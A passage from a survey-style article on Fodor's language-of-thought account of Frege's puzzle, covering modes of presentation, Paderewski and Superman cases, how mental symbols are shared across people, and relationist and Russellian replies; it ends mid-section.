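Stainton and Viger count at least eight places in five pages where Fodor restates his question about senses. They take him to be asking what ensures that someone with exactly *n* concepts of a thing has exactly *n* ways of thinking about it, where ways of thinking differ if they have different causes or effects.

They answer that nothing ensures this, because it isn't true. They imagine Juan, a fierce Uruguayan nationalist fluent in English and Spanish. He is slightly more likely to infer that Latin philosophers were gifted when he thinks "Cicerón vivía en Roma" than when he thinks "Cicero lived in Rome". So he has two ways of thinking about Cicero. But Frege would surely have said that the two names have the same sense, even for Juan.

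Frege said that words can differ in "tone" or "coloring" while expressing the same thought. He took tone to be mental, so he could agree that something in Juan's head makes his two ways of thinking different, but he would have denied that this was a difference in sense. On this account, what Fodor calls a mode of presentation is a mixture of sense and tone.

Fodor might answer that people could also grasp a single sense in different ways, apart from any difference in tone. Stainton and Viger reply, following Michael Dummett, that grasping a sense means understanding an expression that has it, and so being able to use that expression correctly. They reject the idea that it means standing in some relation to the sense, as one might look at a diagram. Different expressions may have the same sense, and so offer several ways of grasping it, but these ways will differ in tone. Stainton and Viger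 admit that this view brings in a little holism, because nobody can use one word correctly without knowing how to use others, but they see no reason for a Fregean to mind.

This seems a good defence of Frege, but it is less useful to someone looking for a physical account of content. Using a word correctly means using it in accordance with its meaning in the language, so this ability cannot be what gives mental symbols their content. The Fregean must also explain why the difference between "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" is not one of tone, if a difference in tone can make Juan reason differently about Cicero. The natural answer is that Juan knows that Cicero is Cicerón, whereas the astronomer can rationally doubt that Hesperus is Phosphorus. But this answer applies Frege's criterion of difference, which Fodor thought gives the wrong results.

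### Doubting that bachelors are unmarried men

This argument relies on a kind of case that the philosopher Benson Mates had described. Suppose that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms. Fred may wonder whether John understands that bachelors are unmarried men without wondering whether John understands that unmarried men are unmarried men. By Frege's test, the two thoughts are different, but they differ only in that one involves BACHELOR where the other involves UNMARRIED MAN. If synonyms have the same sense, the thoughts cannot differ in sense.

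Another of Fodor's examples uses made-up words. Suppose someone tells you only that a flang is a machine part and that a glanf is a machine part. You seem to have learned the same thing about each, and you would draw the same inferences. You can still sensibly wonder whether flangs are glanfs, but not whether flangs are flangs. Fodor concluded that this difference has nothing to do with meaning. If "a" and "b" are different names, the step from "a is F" to "b is F" needs a further premise, whatever the names mean. Modes of presentation are therefore more like forms of words than like senses.

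The example also counts against the idea that inferences distinguish the astronomer's concepts, because the inferences about flangs and glanfs are the same. A Fregean could reply that the senses differ because you think of flangs as the parts called "flangs" and of glanfs as the parts called "glanfs". But then the difference between the two forms produces the difference in sense, which is close to what Fodor was claiming.

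In *Reference and Naturalism*, Akeel Bilgrami objects to Fodor's use of Mates. Fred's doubt about John makes sense only if John may not know the sense of his own word "bachelor". That is possible if the sense of a word is whatever his community means by it, since John may not have learned this properly. But someone who uses senses to solve Frege's puzzle can say that John's senses are his own conceptions of things. If he thinks of bachelors as unmarried men, Fred has nothing to doubt, and if he does not, "bachelor" and "unmarried man" have different senses for him. People can be wrong about their own thoughts because of inattention or self-deception, but Bilgrami thinks that a theory of senses should not add another way of being wrong.

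Bilgrami makes the same reply about Pierre, the Frenchman who does not realise that London is the city he calls "Londres". Fodor had argued that "London" translates "Londres" if anything translates anything, so the two names are synonyms and Pierre's doubts do not show that they differ in meaning. Bilgrami answers that the names are synonyms in English and French but need not be in Pierre's own thinking.

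Bilgrami's reply works for "bachelor", where a public definition may differ from what someone has in mind. It does not seem to work for flangs and glanfs, because you have the same conception of both, apart from their names. It also makes it harder to explain how different people could grasp the same sense, as Frege thought they could, because each person's senses would be his own conceptions of things.

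### One name and two symbols

So far, the difference between the mental symbols has gone with a difference between words. Kripke's example of Peter and Paderewski has only one word. *Let's Talk About Paderewski* points out that Peter's mistake is easy to make, because it is fairly unlikely that one person would be both a famous pianist and a famous statesman. Kripke's puzzle is about what Peter believes:

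1. When Peter thinks of the pianist, he sincerely accepts "Paderewski had musical talent". So he believes that Paderewski had musical talent.
2. When he thinks of the politician, he sincerely accepts "Paderewski had no musical talent". So he believes that Paderewski had no musical talent.
3. So his beliefs contradict each other.
4. But he is not irrational, and no amount of logic would show him his mistake.

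The argument does not replace one name with another, so we cannot escape it by banning such replacements in belief reports.

Fodor returned to Frege's puzzle in *LOT 2: The Language of Thought Revisited* (2008), where he argued that the language of thought solves both it and the puzzle about Paderewski. Peter has one word for Paderewski but two mental symbols, A and B. He has stored "A had musical talent" and "B had no musical talent". The contents of these sentences contradict each other, because A and B both refer to Paderewski. But if Peter detects contradictions by finding a sentence and its negation in his memory, he will not notice this one, because that process responds only to the form of the sentences, and A and B are different symbols.

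*When Fodor Met Frege* (*Erkenntnis*, 2015) argues that most of what Fodor says about Frege's problem in the book is mistaken. Fodor's solution leaves unclear whether Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent. Fodor can describe what is in Peter's head and explain why Peter is not being irrational. But the sentence "Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent" contains a public name, which corresponds equally well to A and to B. In his 1989 paper, Fodor had suggested that a report can indicate which symbol someone uses by containing words that resemble it. This does not help when the same word goes with both symbols.

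Bilgrami had criticised this sort of answer ten years before *LOT 2*. "London" and "Londres" differ in form, and Fodor could use that difference to explain Pierre's beliefs. The Paderewski case showed that the same puzzle can arise for a single name, so Fodor has to say that Peter has two mental names for it. But if these are names too, Bilgrami sees no reason why the puzzle could not arise again for one of them. Someone might reason just as Peter does with only one name in his mental language.

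If this happened, Fodor could say that there must be two mental names, because otherwise the person would be irrational. The way the person reasons would then settle how many symbols he has, rather than some independent fact about their form. Bilgrami says that functional role would then determine syntax. Or Fodor could insist that there is only one symbol, and that the person is therefore irrational. To be sure of this in advance, Fodor would have to assume a perfect match between shapes in the brain and kinds of thought, a view he had always rejected.

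Fodor has a partial answer. Peter's mental computations do not operate on the word "Paderewski", so he can have two concepts for that one word. But a mental symbol is by definition what those computations respond to. If both of Peter's sentences contained A and the process that looks for contradictions compared them, it would find one. If it never compared them, Peter would just be failing to put two thoughts together, as we all sometimes do, and there would be no special puzzle about names.

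On this answer, form is not just shape. Two marks in the brain count as the same symbol because the brain's processes treat them as the same. Bilgrami thinks any appeal to functional role leads to a second kind of content, and from there to holism. This doesn't obviously follow, because Fodor can say that a symbol's role helps determine which symbol it is, while its causal relations to the world determine what it means. The role also may not depend on everything a person believes. For one person's reasoning, it may be enough that his brain treats two marks as interchangeable. It is harder to say when different people have the same symbol, and Aydede (1998) argues in *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles* that Fodor's concepts cannot be shared at all.

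### Minds without meanings

Fodor's last book on the subject was *Minds without Meanings* (2015), written with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. It defends what they call purely referential semantics, the view that a concept's only content is its reference. According to Penguin Random House's description, the book reviews several proposals about concepts, finds that all of them take content to consist of both sense and reference, and rejects them.

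According to Jackson's review of *Minds without Meanings*, Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that expressions such as "George Washington" and "our first president" are not synonyms. They object that nobody has explained synonymy, sense or good translation in terms that a natural science could use. But they think causation can explain reference, so they call their view "the only available candidate for a naturalistic science of cognition".

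The causal story begins with perception. As Piattelli-Palmarini (2020), in *Minds with meanings (pace Fodor and Pylyshyn)*, summarises it, people can see something and keep track of it before they have any idea what it is. This connection lets them attach a label to the thing, and in this way they can build up a whole vocabulary of labels with particular referents. (He rejects the theory in favour of one that Noam Chomsky and Paul Pietroski have defended. On their view, meanings are inside the mind, and reference is indirect and often indefinite.)

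An obvious problem is how people can refer to things they can't perceive. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that people could refer to paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, before anyone had a microscope. They argue that reference requires a causal chain from the organism to the thought, and that the microscope has since provided one, so we can now say what people were referring to then. Jackson finds this puzzling because it explains how people can refer to paramecia now, not how they could do so before the microscope. Scientists often suggest that some tiny thing exists and later confirm it by observation. If they had not been referring to that thing all along, the observation could not have confirmed what they said.

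### Unicorns and griffins

The concepts UNICORN and GRIFFIN do not apply to anything, so if the content of a concept is just the things it applies to, the two concepts have the same content. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss three sorts of empty concept: scientific idealisations, such as FRICTIONLESS PLANE and IDEAL GAS; concepts that come from mistakes in natural history; and concepts from fiction, such as TONTO, the concept of the Lone Ranger's companion. They admit that all of these look like counterexamples to their view but deny that they are decisive. We have an intuition that "unicorn" and "griffin" differ in meaning, but they say that intuitions in semantics are like observations in the hard sciences, which one has to take seriously but which may be wrong.

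One could treat these as more Frege cases. UNICORN and GRIFFIN are different mental symbols, so they are different concepts even if their content is the same. Someone could then believe in unicorns but not griffins for the same reason that the astronomer can believe that Hesperus is bright but not that Phosphorus is.

But the cases differ. The astronomer's two beliefs must be true or false together, because both are about Venus. "There are unicorns" and "There are griffins" are both false, but one could have been true without the other. Jackson objects that people who believed in unicorns were making a different claim from people who believed in griffins, and that we have different reasons for rejecting the two claims. Similarly, he argues, someone marking exam answers about frictionless planes and ideal gases has to know what would make each answer correct, and this is different for the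 two concepts. He concludes that the difference is semantic, and that one can see this without relying on intuitions about synonymy. This seems right, because a difference between two symbols can explain why someone has one belief and lacks another, but not why the beliefs would be true in different circumstances.

Jackson suggests that Fodor and Pylyshyn could have said that concepts refer to properties. Being a unicorn and being a griffin are different properties, even though nothing has either. Having a liver and having a kidney are also different properties, even though the same creatures have both. Fodor's earlier theory had allowed something like this, because there could be a law about what unicorns would cause if there were any. But Jackson wonders how much such a view would differ from the traditional theories of meaning that the book rejects. If the content of UNICORN is what something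 would have to be like to be a unicorn, it resembles what many philosophers have called an intension. Laws about such properties may also be hard to find. Jacob complains that Fodor's theory already requires laws of nature to cover too many properties, and being a unicorn and being a frictionless plane would add two more.

A theory that explains content only by reference could also say that UNICORN is complex. Perhaps its parts refer to horses and horns, while the parts of GRIFFIN refer to lions and eagles. This difference would explain why different things would have to exist for the two concepts to apply. But the content of a complex concept would then have to include the referents of its parts and how they combine, not just the things the whole concept applies to. Many concepts that we express with a single word would also be complex, which Fodor had spent much of his career denying. And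 the proposal does not help with TONTO, which seems to be a simple name with no referent.

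## 1998–2011: When two people share a mental symbol

In *Concepts*, Fodor listed five conditions that any theory of concepts has to meet. One is publicity, the requirement that concepts be "the sorts of things that lots of people can, and do, share". He thought this condition was empirical but not negotiable, and he had long used it against theories that make a concept depend on its inferential role. But on his own account, a concept is a pair of a referent and a mental symbol. Two people who think about dogs share a referent, but they share a concept only if their symbols are also the same.

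Aydede asks what would make symbols in two people's heads the same. When two people each write "dog", they write the same word, because their marks are tokens of a single type. Fodor thought that mental symbols were like this, and that Frege was wrong to suppose that people could not share anything mental. He compared Frege's reasoning to arguing that spines aren't things because being a vertebrate is a universal. Aydede doesn't dispute this, but Fodor still needs a rule for sorting symbols in different heads into types, and Aydede argues that Fodor's other views leave him without one.

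### Form, reference and causal role

Suppose a second astronomer also has two symbols for Venus and does not know that both refer to the same planet. We want to know which of these symbols, if either, is of the same type as H, the first astronomer's symbol for the evening planet.

In *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, Rupert (2008) doubts that we can identify shared symbols by comparing them physically. The number of neurons and the connections between them vary greatly from one person to another, so two people are very unlikely to have matching structures. He adds that symbols would also differ if they were patterns into which the brain's activity tends to settle, because these patterns depend on a person's innate endowment and past experience. Fodor did not expect a concept such as DOG to have the same physical form in everyone.

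Fodor cannot instead say that two symbols match if they refer to the same thing, because he had introduced symbols to distinguish concepts with the same referent. Under that rule, both of the second astronomer's symbols would match H, and both would match P, the first astronomer's symbol for the morning planet, because all four refer to Venus. H would also match P.

That leaves causal role, or what a symbol does in someone's thinking. Fodor seemed to favour this option in *Concepts*, where he distinguished mental symbols by their effects. Aydede finds this baffling, because if Fodor's own argument from holism shows that people do not share inferential roles, it seems to show that they do not share symbols typed by their roles either.

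Aydede also notes that this brings Fodor close to a view he opposed, on which a concept's content consists of its reference and its role in the thinker's head. If Fodor types symbols by their roles, he too pairs a reference with a role. He calls the pair a concept and only the reference its content, but this does not make the role any easier for two people to share.

### A common mental alphabet

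A defender of Fodor could say that the argument from holism applies only to inferences that might belong to a concept's meaning. Perhaps symbols have something like a spelling, which has nothing to do with meaning. If every brain used the same mental alphabet, we could compare the spelling of two people's symbols without considering what either person infers.

Aydede replies that we identify ordinary letters by their shapes. If mental letters are shapes in the brain, we again have to compare brains. If they are not, we have to identify them by their effects, and the only plausible way to do this is through generalizations such as "someone who has a belief containing this symbol tends to have a belief containing that one". These generalizations do not mention meaning, but they parallel inferences such as "it's a dog, so it's an animal". We would have to decide which of them count, and Fodor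 had said that there is no principled way to do so.

Even if there were a common alphabet, it might not help determine whether two people share a mental symbol. Two offices can use the same letters and digits but file the same customer under different codes. Likewise, swapping H and P would have made no difference to the first astronomer's thinking, so the second astronomer might use them the other way round.

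Margolis and Laurence (2007), in *The Ontology of Concepts*, illustrate the problem with a case about Noam Chomsky. At a party, Bob hears some guests discuss Noam Chomsky, a famous writer on politics. Later he hears others discuss Noam Chomsky, a famous writer on linguistics. He assumes they are two people and forms two concepts, but soon forgets everything except that each is a famous writer. The two concepts now have the same role, yet Bob can still think that one man is not the other. So something besides role must distinguish the concepts, and their spelling seems suitable. Now suppose Anne has one concept of Chomsky and also remembers only that he is a famous writer. Nothing determines which of Bob's concepts matches hers.

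Margolis and Laurence do not mind this result, because it isn't obvious that either of Bob's concepts has a better claim than the other. It is harder to accept in a variant of the case about George Orwell, whose real name was Eric Blair:

| Concept | Refers to | Associated name | Role in thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne's | Orwell | "George Orwell" | R1 |
| Bob's first | Orwell | "George Orwell" | R1 |
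| Bob's second | Orwell | "Eric Blair" | R2 |

Here Anne's concept seems to match Bob's first and not his second. But all three have the same referent, so if we cannot compare the spellings of mental symbols in different people, Fodor has to say that Bob's two concepts match Anne's equally well.

### Running towards Superman

One could treat this as a puzzle about counting concepts that need not worry a psychologist. Aydede therefore adds an argument about behaviour. Suppose again that Superman is real and that few people know he is Clark Kent. People feel safer when they believe that Superman is present. In danger, they will run towards the place where they think Superman is, but they would not run there if they thought that only Clark Kent was there. His argument comes to this:

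1. "People feel safer when they believe that Superman is present" is true, but it becomes false if we replace "Superman" with "Clark Kent".
2. So what it says about people does not depend only on whom they are thinking about.
3. So it depends on how they are thinking of him, which for Fodor means on which mental symbol they are using.
4. A generalization about the symbols of many people requires some way of matching symbols across people.
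5. Fodor has no such way.
6. So he cannot state the generalization, although ordinary people state it and rely on it without difficulty.

The Superman case is worse for Fodor than the story of Oedipus, which concerns one man's bad luck, because a whole crowd may run towards Superman and such cases are common. If Frege cases are only exceptions to laws about reference, as Fodor had argued, no law explains what the people in the crowd have in common, and it is a mystery how the rest of us predict their behaviour so well.

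### Sharing only what the symbols refer to

Perhaps Fodor was speaking loosely, and only contents have to be public. He states his laws only in terms of what people's thoughts refer to, so they can apply to you and me even if our symbols for dogs have nothing in common. Aydede thinks Fodor probably meant content when he explained publicity.

Gifford's (2016) dissertation, *Structuring Thought*, defends much of Fodor's theory but goes further and rejects the requirement that people be able to share concepts. Gifford proposes that communication needs only counterparts, and that we should type symbols by certain physical properties. If nobody has to share a symbol, differences between brains are no objection to typing symbols this way.

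This reply, however, requires Fodor to give up publicity as he stated it, and it weakens one of his main objections to his opponents. If he can say that people share reference but not symbols, his opponents can say that people share reference but not inferential roles. The reply also does not explain the behaviour of the crowd. Fodor told Aydede that he accepted this consequence, and that his view gave no explanation in terms of content when behaviour depends on the details of someone's mode of presentation. Aydede answers that when people say Oedipus did not know that Jocasta was his mother, they do not seem to be describing the machinery in his brain.

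Margolis and Laurence suggest that Fodor let causal roles explain behaviour without making them part of what a concept is. Anne and Bob each have a concept with the role R1, so these concepts affect them in much the same way, whether or not we call them the same concept. A shared language also helps people's pairs of concepts develop in parallel, because when people hear something about Orwell under the name "George Orwell", they usually store it with whatever else they have learned under that name.

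This seems to be the right explanation of why the crowd behaves alike, but it concedes a lot to the holist. Margolis and Laurence say that Fodor and the holist now disagree about little more than how to classify the factors that explain behaviour. Both appeal to reference, form and role, and both must allow that roles vary from person to person. If Fodor's explanations need only rough similarity of role, it is hard to see why a holist's should need more.

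### Pairs of symbols within one head

Schneider's 2005 proposal avoids comparing one person's symbols with another's. Her principle, which Rupert quotes, is roughly that, other things being equal, people will appear to act irrationally towards a thing if they have two symbols for it, have not linked them as symbols for the same thing, and need to link them for the action to succeed. This applies to anyone who has such a pair of symbols, whether or not anyone else has the same pair.

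In Rupert's version of the Superman case, a powerful villain approaches a crowd while Clark Kent stands near some television cameras. Those who know he is Superman beg him to put on his costume and fight, and the others run away. Each person who runs has one symbol for the hero she wishes were there and another, not linked to it, for the reporter she can see.

This explains why they do not ask Kent for help, but not why they run, since having two unlinked symbols does not by itself lead to any particular action. So Rupert also describes each person's active symbol by the contents of the other symbols connected with it. Her symbol for the reporter leads to thoughts that he is mild-mannered and weak, and people generally flee a powerful attacker if their only companion seems weak. Rupert calls the account "quasi-syntactic" because it uses both the form of symbols and the contents of the symbols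 connected with them.

Rupert treats the generalization about feeling safer in the same way. It applies to anyone who has a symbol that refers to Superman and that becomes active when her symbols for wearing a red cape and being able to fly become active. It is true if that symbol, when active, leads her to think that she is safe. Fodor asked him how this avoids holism, since no two people connect exactly the same things with Superman. Rupert answered that people whose behaviour has the same explanation need to share only the beliefs that cause it.

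Often the generalization doesn't need to mention symbols at all. Let S be someone's symbol for the hero and K her symbol for the reporter. She has stored "S is powerful" and "K is near", but she cannot derive "Someone powerful is near" because S and K do not match. A person who knows the secret can derive it. He therefore has a belief that she lacks, which is not about Superman in particular and has different truth conditions from anything she believes. Fodor could state a law that people who think a powerful friend is near feel safer, and it would apply correctly both to people who know the secret and to those who don't. So the third line of Aydede's argument seems too quick. What people believe about a man's powers can explain their behaviour, and we need their symbols only to explain why some of them lack the relevant belief.

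This works less well if Superman comforts someone directly, as a mother's arrival comforts a small child, without her thinking about what he can do. For the generalization to cover her, Rupert has to mention her symbol for Superman and identify it by its connections. But someone who knows Superman only from the radio may never have heard of the cape, and it is unclear how many of the usual connections a person can lack before the generalization stops applying to her.

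Rupert's view also has two awkward consequences. First, it gives up the idea that psychological explanations mention only reference, since the difference between two symbols now helps to explain what people do. Second, if having a concept of something means having a simple symbol for it, anyone who has a concept of Superman has a concept of Clark Kent, because they are the same person. Rupert says that someone can still have a *conception* of Superman, which includes beliefs about him, without having a conception of Clark Kent.

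The proposal still requires that each person keep the same symbols over time, even though the neurons that realise them and their causal roles change. Rupert suggests that two groups of neurons realise the same symbol if the earlier group gradually became the later one by losing some neurons and recruiting others. This may work for one person, but it cannot match symbols in different people, because one person's neurons do not descend from another's.

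### Why inference seems to belong to content

According to Rupert, Jesse Prinz objected to Fodor in 2002 that we tell people's thoughts apart by what they infer, not by the form of anything in their heads, so the difference between the thoughts must lie in their content. In his example, Mary knows that Mark Twain wrote *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* but has never heard that Twain's real name was Samuel Clemens. It seems obvious that she does not believe Clemens wrote it.

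Rupert argues that this impression is an illusion that comes from how we learn words. Suppose a parent points at a zebra and says "Look at the fep zebra". A child is unlikely to think that "fep" means *striped*, because all zebras have stripes and the word would add nothing. If the parent instead says "Look at that fep animal", she might well think of stripes. In both cases, she uses inference to work out the meaning. Rupert also cites an experiment in which four-year-olds learned words better when adults told them something about the word than when adults only showed them a picture.

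Children probably also rely on a rule of thumb that if adults draw different inferences from two words, the words refer to different things. The rule is useful but sometimes fails. A child who has learned "uncle" and "brother" in different settings may refuse to believe that Uncle Henry is her father's brother. Rupert thinks adults make a similar mistake about Twain and Clemens. Inferences help connect a word or mental symbol with its referent, and we come to think of them as part of its content.

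He gives a more speculative account of how we acquire the concept of content. Learning that zebras have stripes helps a child find zebras, but learning that Pegasus has wings doesn't help her find Pegasus. She may therefore come to associate having a real referent with inferences that help her identify things, although on Rupert's theory a symbol gets its content from the causal connection.

This story would explain why content seems to include inference even if it does not. But if content did include inference, children would also have to learn inferences to learn words, and adults would have the same impression. So the story weakens the impression as evidence against Fodor, but does not show that the impression is false. Rupert says he is defending the Russellian view against one objection, not arguing for it directly.

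Rupert's answer also helps with Aydede's complaint about Oedipus. He says that speakers can keep track of differences between mental symbols without knowing it. We avoid saying that Mary believes that Clemens wrote the book unless she has come across that name in the right way, because saying so would lead people to expect the wrong behaviour from her. However, on Rupert's view she did believe that Clemens wrote the book, so he has to say that she is wrong about her own mind when she later learns who Clemens was and insists that she had not believed it.

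### Symbols typed by everything they do

Schneider also defends a psychology whose laws mention only reference, but she thinks that the theory needs a definition of a symbol. In *The Language of Thought* (2011), she types symbols by the whole of their role in the algorithms of the central system, the part of the mind that brings together information from different sources in reasoning and decision. Two tokens are of the same type if they do exactly the same work in all of these algorithms. Schneider and Katz (2011), in *Rethinking the language of thought*, give three arguments for this definition:

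- The classical view of computation, on which the language of thought depends, already types symbols in this way.
- Without it, thinking would not be the processing of symbols.
- Cognitive science needs a kind defined by its total role, because otherwise its explanations will be incomplete or its generalizations will have counterexamples.

To illustrate the last argument, suppose we counted H and P as one symbol although only H makes the astronomer think of evenings. A law that this symbol makes him think of evenings would be false of some of its tokens, and psychologists who ignored the difference could not explain when he looks west. This shows that psychologists have to mention such differences. It is less clear that every such difference must mean a different symbol, since a biologist can explain why two dogs behave differently without assigning them to different species.

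The theory readily separates the astronomer's two symbols, but it makes two people very unlikely to share a symbol. Schneider accepts this. In a reply to Piccinini (2006) in *On Individuating LOT Symbols*, a blog post about a draft of her paper on symbols, she says she wanted to assume the worst about holism and show that psychology would still be possible. People would fall under the same laws about reference even if they shared few or no symbols. One of her examples of a generalization that ignores the details of anyone's computations is the moon illusion, in which the moon looks larger near the horizon. But she thinks such generalizations mostly identify what needs explaining, and the explanation comes from breaking a capacity down into simpler ones. The generalization about Superman is also not of this kind, and she would still need to appeal to unlinked pairs of symbols for it.

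Piccinini worries that nobody could discover a symbol's total role, since this might require testing a person in every possible condition. He proposes using its "primitive" role instead, which is how it affects the system's basic components and operations. People with the same basic architecture could then share symbols. In reply, Schneider doubts that neuroscience has any clear way to identify such roles in the central system.

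Even if neuroscientists found primitive roles, those roles might not solve Aydede's problem. A system could treat H and P as different but otherwise handle all names alike. Their primitive roles would then show that the first astronomer has two symbols, but not which one matches a given symbol in the second astronomer's mind. Total roles include the facts that would settle the match, such as which symbol evening sightings produce, but they also include much that differs between any two people.

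According to Schneider and Katz, this theory of symbols leads to a new theory of concepts, "pragmatic atomism". A concept still consists of a referent and a symbol with no meaningful parts, but the symbol's role in classifying and reasoning is part of its nature, so findings about how quickly people recognise or categorise something can be findings about the concept itself. Fodor had called pragmatism about concepts a catastrophe, and Schneider replies that his theory was committed to it all along. She therefore keeps his atomism and his view of content but gives up the publicity of concepts, which had been one of his chief reasons for excluding roles from them.

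### A few judgements that everyone makes

Another option is to count some inferences, but not all, as part of a concept. In his dissertation *Concepts*, Rives (2005) looks for a position between Fodor, who explains Frege cases by the form of symbols, and Christopher Peacocke, who holds that concepts are essentially tied to reasons and rationality. Rives defends what he calls Judgment Pragmatism, the view that having a concept depends on making certain judgements, whether or not they amount to knowledge.

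If having a concept requires only a few particular judgements, people can share it while disagreeing about almost everything else. For instance, someone might have to judge that brothers are male to have the concept BROTHER, but need no view about whether they are good company. People who share a concept can also have different mental symbols for it. Rives reports an example of Georges Rey's in which one person's concept CITY goes with a mental predicate like "is a city" and another's with one like "is a metropolis".

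But this requires a principled distinction between the inferences that help make up a concept and those that only reflect what someone believes, and Fodor had denied that one exists. Rives argues that Quine's and Fodor's objections to such a distinction are not decisive, and that drawing it is part of explaining how people think. So he gives up Fodor's claim that no inferences are part of a concept, and his view depends on psychologists finding that some inferences have a special status.

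That seems more likely for BROTHER than for SUPERMAN. It is hard to name a judgement that everyone must make to think of Superman, since a person can have the concept without knowing that he flies or wears a cape. The same is true of the astronomers' concepts of Venus. Bob makes the same judgements with both of his concepts of Chomsky, so judgements cannot distinguish them. For names, a theory like this would still have to distinguish concepts by their form, so it would also need an account of when two people's symbols match.

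## 2007–2024: Coordinated thoughts and a new defence of reference-only content

Schneider explained Frege cases as ones in which a person has two symbols for the same thing but has not linked them. Other philosophers have studied the link itself, which they call coordination, and some argue that it is part of a thought's content.

Fine (2007), in *Semantic Relationism*, explains coordination with beliefs about the Roman orator Cicero, also known as Tully. Compare two people:

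- Clara believes that Cicero was a Roman and that Cicero was an orator.
- David believes that Cicero was a Roman and that Tully was an orator. He does not know that Cicero is Tully.

If content is only reference, Clara's first belief has the same content as David's first, and her second the same as his second. But Clara can conclude that there was a Roman orator, and David can't. Clara's two beliefs, unlike David's, are coordinated, because she holds them as beliefs about a single man.

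Coordination differs from believing an identity. Someone who watches a snake uncoil does not judge that the coiled snake and the straight one are identical, because she experiences it as one snake throughout. By contrast, if David learns that Cicero is Tully, he makes a judgement, and he can still regard it as something he learned. In *Relational Approaches to Frege's Puzzle*, Gray describes this as the difference between presupposing an identity and asserting it. Fine adds that a further belief could not explain what coordinates Clara's two beliefs, because it would have to be about the man in each and so would itself have to be coordinated with both.

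### Content that belongs to a pair

A Fregean says that David thinks of Cicero under two senses while Clara thinks of him under one, so the difference lies in their individual beliefs. A Russellian says that the contents of their beliefs are the same and that Clara and David differ only in how their minds hold them. Fine, who calls his view semantic relationism, agrees with the Russellian about each belief taken singly, but holds that Clara's pair of beliefs has a different content from David's pair.

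Gray compares coordination, as Fregeans understand it, to being soulmates, which depends on what each person is like. Coordination as Fine understands it is more like being married, which nobody could discover by studying the two people's characters.

To write down the content of a pair, we can number Cicero's appearances in it:

Cicero₁ was a Roman; Cicero₂ was an orator.

The numbers only mark positions, and the man is the same in both. Fine then adds a grouping of the positions:

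Clara: {Cicero₁, Cicero₂}

David: {Cicero₁}, {Cicero₂}

The grouping makes no difference to whether the beliefs are true. It records which appearances the thinker treats as appearances of one man.

Fine first met the problem in mathematics. The conditions "x > 0" and "y > 0" differ only in notation, so "x" and "y" seem to mean the same. Yet some pairs of numbers satisfy "x > y", while no number satisfies "x > x". Fine concluded that the difference lies in how the two variables in each formula are related, and that this relation does not come from what either variable means by itself.

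He also argues against senses. In his example, a woman in a perfectly symmetrical universe sees one man, Bruce, double and takes him to be two people. She believes the same things about each. She has two sets of thoughts about Bruce, but it is hard to find two ways in which she thinks of him. Because one might answer that she sees him from two perspectives, Gray reports a case of James Pryor's about Flugh, a creature whose eyes are on separately moving stalks. Flugh has two exactly similar experiences of one sphere and no sense of how the places it sees are related, so it cannot tell whether there are two spheres. These cases are strange, but they suggest that thoughts can fail to be coordinated without differing in anything one could call a sense.

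A less exotic argument compares different people's thoughts. Peter thinks that Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman are two men. His friend Masha knows that they are one. Peter and Masha agree that Paderewski is musical, and they agree that he is a statesman. So each of Peter's beliefs is coordinated with one of Masha's, and Masha's are coordinated with each other, but Peter's are not. If coordination were sameness of sense, this would be impossible, because Peter's two senses would both be the same as Masha's, and therefore the same as each other.

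If Fine is right, an informational theory could assign every mental symbol its correct referent and still leave out some content. Clara's and David's beliefs have the same causal connections to Cicero, so the missing content has to come from how the beliefs are related inside each head. One possible explanation is that Clara keeps both beliefs in one mental file and David keeps his in two. Fine thinks this gets the explanation backwards, because beliefs belong in one file only if they already represent their object as the same. But a physical process might put two beliefs in one file, and being in the same file might coordinate them. Fodor held a view of this kind, since he thought that beliefs are coordinated by sharing a mental symbol.

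*Solving Frege's Puzzle* (Heck 2012) defends a related position, on which people can have different beliefs with the same content. Gray classifies this position as formal relationism. It treats coordination as a relation between the vehicles of thought, whatever these turn out to be, and allows psychological explanations to mention this relation directly. On this view, explanations in terms of beliefs and desires never appeal to content alone.

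### As fine as explanation requires

In *Frege Cases and Rationalizing Explanations*, published online in *Noûs* in 2024, Almotahari and Gray defend the Russellian view against both Fregeans and relationists. They start from the idea that the content of beliefs and desires is whatever it has to be for explanations that cite them to work. We should therefore distinguish contents exactly as finely as those explanations require.

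They assume that these explanations rely on ceteris paribus laws, which hold when other things are equal, and that more basic states implement the laws. Their model is again the law that ravens are black. Ravens differ in their genes, and some combinations prevent a bird from producing black pigment. An albino raven is only an exception to the law, because its genes make it a raven in a way that is abnormal with respect to colour.

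One could replace the law with a stricter one, that birds with certain genes are black, and add another about the genes that give birds two wings. These laws would have fewer exceptions, but they would look unrelated. Yet black feathers helped ravens partly because of their other features, including their wings, so natural selection maintained these features together. Biologists can state this connection only if they have laws about ravens. A few exceptions to a law can therefore be a sign that scientists have found a real kind rather than missed one.

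### Frederica and her neighbour

Frederica has an eccentric neighbour, Stefani Germanotta, whom she wants to be happy. She does not know that Stefani is the singer Lady Gaga.

- In Case 1, Frederica comes to believe that Stefani is unhappy, and phones to cheer her up.
- In Case 2, Frederica believes that Lady Gaga is unhappy, but thinks that Stefani is fine. She has no special interest in Lady Gaga, so she does nothing.

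Almotahari and Gray propose this law: other things being equal, if someone wants a person to be happy and believes that the same person is unhappy, she will try to cheer that person up. The law specifies only whom the belief and the desire are about. It explains Case 1 but seems to make a false prediction in Case 2, where Frederica also wants a certain woman to be happy and believes that the woman is unhappy.

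Their answer is that Frederica is like the albino raven. The law requires a belief and a desire about one person, and in Case 2 she has both, but they are not coordinated. She therefore meets the law's condition in an abnormal way. In general, someone who does not do what a law predicts is no counterexample to it if:

1. The law requires two or more of her attitudes to be about the same thing.
2. Her attitudes are about the same thing, but are not coordinated.

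As with Oedipus, the abnormality is relative to a particular law, and Frederica's desire that Stefani be happy can explain many other things she does.

Fodor had also called Frege cases exceptions, but he argued that every psychology has to exclude them because no psychology can treat the success of rational action as an accident. Almotahari and Gray do not rely on that argument, and as far as they understand it, they sympathise with its critics. (Heck reports in a note that Fodor himself later abandoned the strategy.)

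### Senses that do no work

So far, a Fregean could prefer a different law: Frederica will try to cheer someone up if she wants that person to be happy and believes that the person is unhappy, and thinks of the person under the same sense in both attitudes. This law would not cover Case 2.

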